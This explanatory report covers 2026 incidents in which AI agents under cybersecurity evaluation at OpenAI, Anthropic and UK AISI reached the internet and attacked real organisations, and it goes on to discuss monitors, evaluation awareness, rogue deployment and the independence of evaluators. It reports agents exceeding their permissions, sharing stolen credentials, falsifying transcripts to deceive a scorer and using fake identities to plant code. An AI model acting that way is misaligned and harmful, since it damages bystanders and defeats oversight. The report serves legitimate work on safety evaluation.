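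METR's account of the agents' motives is more convincing because it draws on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. But the investigators could not read all of this, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught the model making several errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications that agents made while testing ways to deceive the scorer.

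OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts came only from those that had used the message board. So the investigators could describe how agents joined the attack, but could not compare those agents with the ones that never found the board.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its explanation of how training contributed. OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning from a training run that helped produce the main model. It found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data without permission, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an incident investigation should establish whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR's own investigation covered neither question.

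### Writing a test based on the attack

After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to break into systems it should leave alone while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the harness and instructions from its public products instead of the simpler research setup. Even a hundredfold reduction from 700 attacking agents would leave seven, and in the incident a single agent shared the Hugging Face credentials with the rest.

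Reproducing the whole incident is much harder. OpenAI has closed the routes the agents used and locked away the internal model responsible for most of the attack. The behaviour also depended on having many agents. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a test of a single agent would almost certainly miss the problem, a test of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of producing a board, and a run with 30,000 would have a 95% chance.

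Evaluators also need to keep the conditions the same when they rerun the test on later models. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had larger reasoning budgets. If evaluators gave a new model a smaller budget, it could appear safer than the old one even if it wasn't.

Recordings of an incident are more useful for testing a monitor, because a monitor only has to read what happened. OpenAI ran its automated reviewer on some of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch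 a different one.

OpenAI also changed how it runs tests. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they must pause the activity. Under this rule, they would need a good reason to continue a run like the one on June 27, which went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly and rewarding models in training for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken.

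Because of the attack, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and removed it from its list of evaluations. Evaluators usually retire a test because of saturation, but ExploitGym had become too dangerous to run in its existing form. OpenAI still needs to measure the ability that ExploitGym tested, so it has to repair the test or find a replacement.

### Incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records, covering 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of these runs, across three separate incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company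 had left the connection open.

The search had to be large because the failures were rare. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The victims would not have reported the problem either, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but decided it was still in a simulation, and its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, so the newer one may have seen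 clearer evidence.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began the review. In its August 31 update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A pause prevents further accidents but leaves the developer with less information about what its new models can do.

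UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar problem in the institute's own work. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. The institute has found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour.

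Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 it took part in. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for one of its 35, or 3%. This gap may overstate how differently the models behave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

The agents reached the internet for different reasons. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic wrongly believed a barrier was in place, and UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test realistic. Better isolation would have helped in each case, but it would not have corrected the tasks. UK AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts, which made the task seem impossible to the agent within the rules, and in two of Anthropic's incidents the model turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. An impossible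 task can lead an agent to attack a stranger's systems if it has internet access and is supposed to attack something, whereas in a programming benchmark such a task just lowers the model's score.

However, UK AISI's agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed, so repairing the tasks would not be enough. The institute now plans to monitor evaluations while they run, require a reason for granting internet access, and check that each task has a solution.

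These organisations published enough detail for others to learn from, but a typical incident database contains much less. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) opens with a two-sentence, AI-generated summary of the cause and consequences. The summary helps people count incidents, but nobody could recreate the test from it without knowing the prompt, tools and network settings.

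### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders noticed some of these problems first. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, and a software maintainer stopped the malicious code from UK AISI's test. People who use AI systems every day also see far more situations than an evaluation team could invent. But they may not know where to report a flaw, or whether they will get into trouble for finding it.

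*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing solutions from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report weaknesses. It calls for a standard report form, so that developers can reproduce and triage flaws more easily, and rules of conduct for researchers looking for them. It also calls for developers to run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, with a system for passing reports to everyone affected.

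Such a system would be useful because different developers' models can have the same flaw. UK AISI saw unauthorised behaviour from both an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in one challenge. A user who had found this in only one of the models might have reported it only to that model's developer, and the other developer would not have known to check.

Longpre and colleagues also ask for legal safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against researchers who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. Researchers often have to break a developer's terms of use to show that a safeguard fails, for example by getting a model to produce dangerous instructions. If they fear a lawsuit, they may not report the flaws they find, or may not look for flaws at all.

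Developers could reasonably object that an attacker might claim to be doing research. Clear rules would reduce this risk, for example by requiring researchers to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw and to leave other people's data alone. A developer can promise not to sue, but its promise doesn't bind a public prosecutor or another company whose systems the researcher enters. Separate laws that require developers to report serious incidents don't protect researchers unless they include a rule that does so.

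Protection alone would not turn reports into tests. An open reporting channel may receive thousands of complaints, many of them duplicates or mere disagreements with an answer. A developer without enough staff to sort them could miss the important ones, as happened with OpenAI's early warnings.

### Real conversations and evaluation awareness

Evaluators can make tests from records of ordinary use before anything goes wrong, if users give permission and the records contain no personal details. For example, they can cut a conversation just before the chatbot's last reply, have a new model write that reply, and grade it. They can reuse the same conversations to test every later model.

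One reason to build tests from real use is evaluation awareness, which is a model's awareness that it is being tested. An invented scenario often contains clues that it is a test, such as a fictional company or a too conveniently placed secret. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the rate at which a model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Apollo's 2026 results for Muse Spark suggest that models have probably not become easier to fool since then.

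Test awareness could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. Evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8% if it recognises 2% of tests, 7.9% if it recognises 20.6%, and only 2% if it recognises 80%. The distortion at 20.6% is modest, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate of awareness may be higher than the rate evaluators observe.

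The 2026 incidents revealed other ways models can misjudge their situation. OpenAI's agents were right that they were in a test but wrong about how it worked, and they attacked another company because of a check that did not exist. Anthropic's models mistook the real world for a test. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems it reached as evidence that someone had staged them. If developers train and test models mostly in simulations, a model may come to assume that its actions have no real consequences.

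Tests based on real conversations contain fewer artificial clues that they are tests, though a model might still notice that an earlier reply was not written in its own style. Replaying recorded sessions works less well for agents. If the old agent opened one file and the new agent opens another, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, so evaluators have to simulate it and may introduce new clues. They can instead give agents copies of real work, as SWE-bench does, but this risks contamination if the work is public.

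Rare failures remain hard to find because evaluators may need tens of thousands of conversations to see one. Developers have that many conversations, but most outside evaluators don't, and users may not want strangers to read theirs.

### Failures that nobody notices

Tests based on incidents reflect the failures that people noticed, which tend to be conspicuous. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server, and UK AISI's agent set off an alert by sending data through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. An agent that did the same things slowly and through ordinary channels might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic found incidents that nobody had reported, but it searched the transcripts specifically for unexpected internet access and might have missed other kinds of failure.

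Evaluators can estimate how many failures they are missing by searching in two independent ways. Suppose automated monitoring finds 20 failures in a set of transcripts, a separate human search finds 10, and 4 appear in both lists. The human search found 4 of the monitor's 20, or a fifth, so its 10 failures are probably about a fifth of the total, which would be 50. The two searches together found 26, leaving about 24 undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate will be too low if the same failures are hard for both searches to find, which is likely when an agent hides its actions.

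A test written for one failure may also miss later ones. When OpenAI rebuilt its server on July 6, it blocked the weaknesses it knew the agents had used. A test for those weaknesses would have shown that the repair worked, but by July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

Evaluators can make such a test more general by writing many versions of it. The agents might share a calendar in one version and a printer queue in another, and the impossible task might involve accounting instead of hacking. The developer could use some versions in training and keep the rest for testing. If a model improves only on the versions it trained on, the developer has probably taught it to avoid known situations without changing how it behaves in new ones.

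## What outside evaluators can see and publish

An outsider who tests a public model can measure how often it misbehaves, but can't tell whether the developer trained it on the same scenarios without seeing the training data. Many safety claims rest on records that only the developer holds, so an evaluator's conclusions depend on what the developer lets it see. Limits on what the evaluator may publish also restrict what everyone else can learn from its work.

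### What each kind of access lets an evaluator check

Anyone can test a public model, and the results describe the product that customers use. They reveal little about any more capable models the developer may be using internally, possibly with fewer safeguards.

Evaluators who get a model before its release can warn the developer while there is still time to act. Since it launched GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. Evaluators need the final candidates too, because further training can add abilities that the early checkpoints lacked.

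Records of a model's written reasoning help explain its actions. If an agent deletes a log file, it may be freeing disk space or hiding what it did, and the action looks the same either way. The record can show which it was doing, as long as the written reasoning reflects the model's real reasons.

An evaluator who has the training data and records can check whether training rewarded the behaviour. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face did not answer that question.

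Staff and internal systems are the best source on how a company uses and monitors its own models. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An evaluator that relies on what the company provides can check whether the company's statements are consistent, but it sees only the documents it is given. With a company computer and a login, it could search for others itself.

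Apollo Research needs most of these kinds of access at once for its assessment of OpenAI, agreed in November 2026. Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work secretly against its developer. It can check the first, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, mainly with the models and enough computing power. It also needs training data and checkpoints to check that training did not encourage subversion, and records of real work inside OpenAI to check that models have not attempted it during internal use. The last claim is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, and to check it Apollo has to see both the reasoning and the monitoring system that reads it.

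Partial access can mislead an evaluator. If a developer shares only the behaviour that its monitors flagged, the evaluator can judge whether the flags were correct but not how much the monitors missed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR proposed in October 2026 that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

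Evaluators also need time. OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack two days on site and later invited them back, for a total of six days. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, by contrast, took about 11 weeks.

### METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that section of the report using non-public material and published its review in May. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's evidence adequately supported that conclusion.

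Much of the problem was Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty even when everyone gives the same answer. Suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all ten say no. The 95% upper bound on the share of all employees who would say yes is still 26%, by the same calculation used for an evaluator that finds all ten planted faults.

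METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. In the example above, correcting this would leave nine answers and raise the upper bound from 26% to 28%, so the error may not have mattered much. But someone who saw only Anthropic's summary of the survey could not have noticed it.

METR raised a more serious objection to the argument itself, saying that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company could then reach dangerous capabilities much sooner than expected while people were still directing all the work, and it would get no warning from a survey about replacing researchers.

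METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them. The evaluations are the better evidence, since a company that had automated an important field might not announce it.

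METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. It then published two reviews, an original covering the report as METR first received it and an update anticipating changes to the public report. METR expected Anthropic's revision to match those changes in content, though not necessarily in wording, and promised another review if any difference materially affected its opinion.

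Even if the report were revised, readers would still have to take much on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

METR recommends that readers use the original review. If METR had published only the updated one, the public would not have learned what was wrong with the report or what METR had asked Anthropic to fix. METR (2026) had done something similar in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and included an appendix on the differences between its reviews. This practice lets outsiders see whether a review had any effect, which they rarely can when a developer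 consults evaluators in private.

### A public report and its private version

In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast.

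The public statement accurately reflected Anthropic's central estimate. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine a factor of 1.3, and would not learn that the company considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

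In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have found it much harder to reach the second conclusion.

### One assessment of four developers

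METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked the company to approve disclosing any non-public information. It then wrote a public report, which did not itself need the companies' approval.

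METR examined whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July fits that warning fairly well, although the agents involved were part of a test that OpenAI's staff had started.

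METR says that any company could leave the pilot without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its information. A company facing a bad result might therefore leave, and the published findings would describe only the companies with better results. Readers can't rule this out, because the report wouldn't show that a company had left.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. It admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers.

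METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and a claim it couldn't solidly defend probably didn't belong in the report anyway. The high bar for challenging redactions is more worrying, because a company could remove a true and useful detail as long as the main conclusion still held without it.

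### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR had much more information from a single company for its November study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between mid-August and late October, it examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR thought the two researchers who worked with it most closely knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring this kind of acceleration.

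METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

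Access to unreleased models changed this estimate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the latest internal models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though with significant uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. People were still directing the research. METR had said that Anthropic's February report omitted this possibility.

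The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an even larger effect, with employees who used the best internal model saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The two figures can both be right, because if AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, their overall speed would about double. But the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, which METR found hard to interpret, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

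### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on the redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

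Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

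That argument is strong for details of training methods. It also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, as McCandlish acknowledged, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary without reading the redacted text. The redactions did not suppress a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. METR reported that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed just after its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down.

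The redactions matter most for predictions. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it warned that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't check METR's conclusion. In a few cases, the company also withheld relevant information from METR because it considered it too sensitive.

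Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. Lawmakers could then examine the evidence without releasing it to every competitor, though they would need experts to interpret it.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

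Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

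Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. They may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. METR can publish its own assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

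METR had less freedom in its November study of research speed, because Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR's employees were working inside Anthropic when the study came out, but McCandlish said that the study had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The heavy redactions in November therefore don't show how Anthropic will behave under the newer terms. METR's first assessment under those terms should be more informative, especially if it also relies on sensitive evidence about training.

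METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, but they don't have an employee's access. Anthropic compares the top tier to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but Anthropic can withdraw it, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

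### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which will cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will help monitor and debug training runs. Transluce, a research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

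| Evaluator and company | Access | Duration | Choice of questions | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company computers, offices and internal tools; staff can talk freely outside three excluded subjects | Began by October 15, 2026 | METR makes its own assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance; METR may criticise them |
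| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI selects | Four months, with a team of six | Four agreed claims about subversion | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from one training run | First phase, limited to that run | METR sets priorities within the agreed run | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
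| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers approved by OpenAI | First phase | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems | First phase | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire will publish lessons as the work goes on; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

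Transluce's work could contribute most directly to better evaluations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will examine the alignment tests OpenAI runs after post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour, and look for what is missing or could be better. An outside team may notice situations that OpenAI never thought to test. The tests will improve only if OpenAI acts on the findings. A second review after OpenAI has changed its tests would show whether it had filled the gaps, much as METR's paired reviews do for Anthropic's reports.

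Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability. His view seems fair, since a specialist who helps fix a training run can make a model safer without giving the public an independent judgement of it.

### Talking to OpenAI's staff

Apollo's agreement has unusually detailed rules about what OpenAI employees say in conversation. Apollo cannot publish something it learned this way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the system's records or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its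 conclusions.

This rule prevents Apollo from publishing an employee's misunderstanding as fact. It works less well when the employee is the only source, which might happen if the monitoring system kept no records. The right to report a refusal is a useful protection, because readers who see several refusals on one subject will know to be suspicious about that subject.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak with. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who is worried about OpenAI's conduct may well decide to keep quiet.

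Even a company that hides nothing can pick the wrong people for an evaluator to interview. Suppose five of its 500 researchers know about a fault. An evaluator who interviews 15 of the 500 at random has about a 14% chance of meeting any of the five. The company could improve those odds by choosing well-informed people, but only for faults it already knows about. If the five could approach the evaluator freely, they could report the fault without being chosen for an interview.

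OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved, and can use a process for getting formal statements about what they learn informally. How restrictive the rules are in practice will depend on how often OpenAI agrees.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, she said, which would show what employees tell one another. An ordinary employee doesn't need permission for each conversation with a colleague, so it is hard to call this access employee-like.

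Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so there is reason to read its commentary with some care, but the restrictions it describes come largely from the published terms. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

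OpenAI says the access is deep. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and those most important for checking key safety claims. The company points out that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and says it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

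Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the accord's terms but not Altman's earlier promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He is still glad the assessments are happening and hopes they are a step toward fuller access. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with limited projects, but a weaker one for falling so far short of what Anthropic offered METR a month earlier, since Anthropic had no standards to follow either.

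With a narrow agreement, readers can more easily see what the evaluator checked. Apollo, for example, has to address four stated claims and list the questions it could not assess. An embedded team with a broad remit might spend months on whatever seemed interesting and leave the public unsure what it had covered. But a narrow agreement can leave out the most important question, and an evaluator who can't explore may not identify it.

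OpenAI added to the doubts when it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors actually got the same access as an employee, and he accused OpenAI of quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise".

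Korbak's view of the access carries some weight because he had seen in his former job what outside investigators needed. Even if he is right about the evaluators' terms, that does not establish why OpenAI dismissed him. Boise State Public Radio reports the former employees' concerns and OpenAI's defence of the programme, but no explanation from the company for the dismissals. Whatever the reason, the departures may make the remaining staff more cautious about talking to assessors, particularly when OpenAI has to know about the conversation.

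If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027. Apollo must say in its two reports which questions it could not assess. It may also say which statements OpenAI declined to confirm and how redactions affected its conclusions. Those passages will be better evidence of how much access Apollo had than Altman's promise or his critics' reading of the terms.

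## Who pays for evaluation and who chooses the evaluator

A developer can decline to renew an evaluator's access, so an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses, even if it would never falsify a result. Fees, shares and job prospects add to the pressure. Other industries have the same problem, and a field experiment in one of them shows how much auditors' reports can change when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them.

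### Bias without fraud

During an assessment, an evaluator has to judge which tests to run, how hard to try before concluding that a model can't do something, and how serious a failure is. Suppose ten such judgements each lower its estimate of a risk by 5%. Each might be defensible, but the final estimate would be about 40% too low.

Repeat contracts give an evaluator a reason to write friendly reports. Suppose it has a $500,000 contract and expects a 90% chance of renewal after a friendly report but only 70% after a harsh one. The harsh report would then cost it $100,000 in expected revenue. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors can come to rely on regular contracts from a single AI company. They also point out that people who leave AI companies to become assessors often hold shares they can't sell for some time, and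 that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have assessed.

An evaluator that charges nothing still depends on developers for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has worked on bills about AI auditors, described what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they were leaving out of their reports. Her account is second-hand and names nobody, so it is evidence that evaluators feel this pressure but not of how often they give in to it. METR provided more direct evidence when it admitted that this kind of pressure affected how it handled four developers' redactions.

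Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A ban on all such ties would therefore exclude many of the best evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms in either direction. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the field is young and has few specialists, so each one who had to wait would be a noticeable loss.

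A developer can also get a favourable report from an evaluator with no bias toward it, because honest evaluators differ in how strict they are. If a developer knows the records of five evaluators and hires the most lenient, that evaluator will on average be 1.16 standard deviations more lenient than the typical one, assuming strictness follows a normal distribution. Funding the evaluation from another source won't solve this problem if the developer still chooses the evaluator.

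### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, Gujarat already recertified auditors every two years, limited how many factories each team could audit, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

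These safeguards did not work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the measurements for a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all of them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the rest in the old one as a control group.

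The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

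Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also made unannounced visits to some factories in the control group to repeat the auditors' readings. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories as above the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

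The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at factories in the new system. The improvement therefore came at least partly from auditors responding to the changed incentives, not just from better auditors joining the new system.

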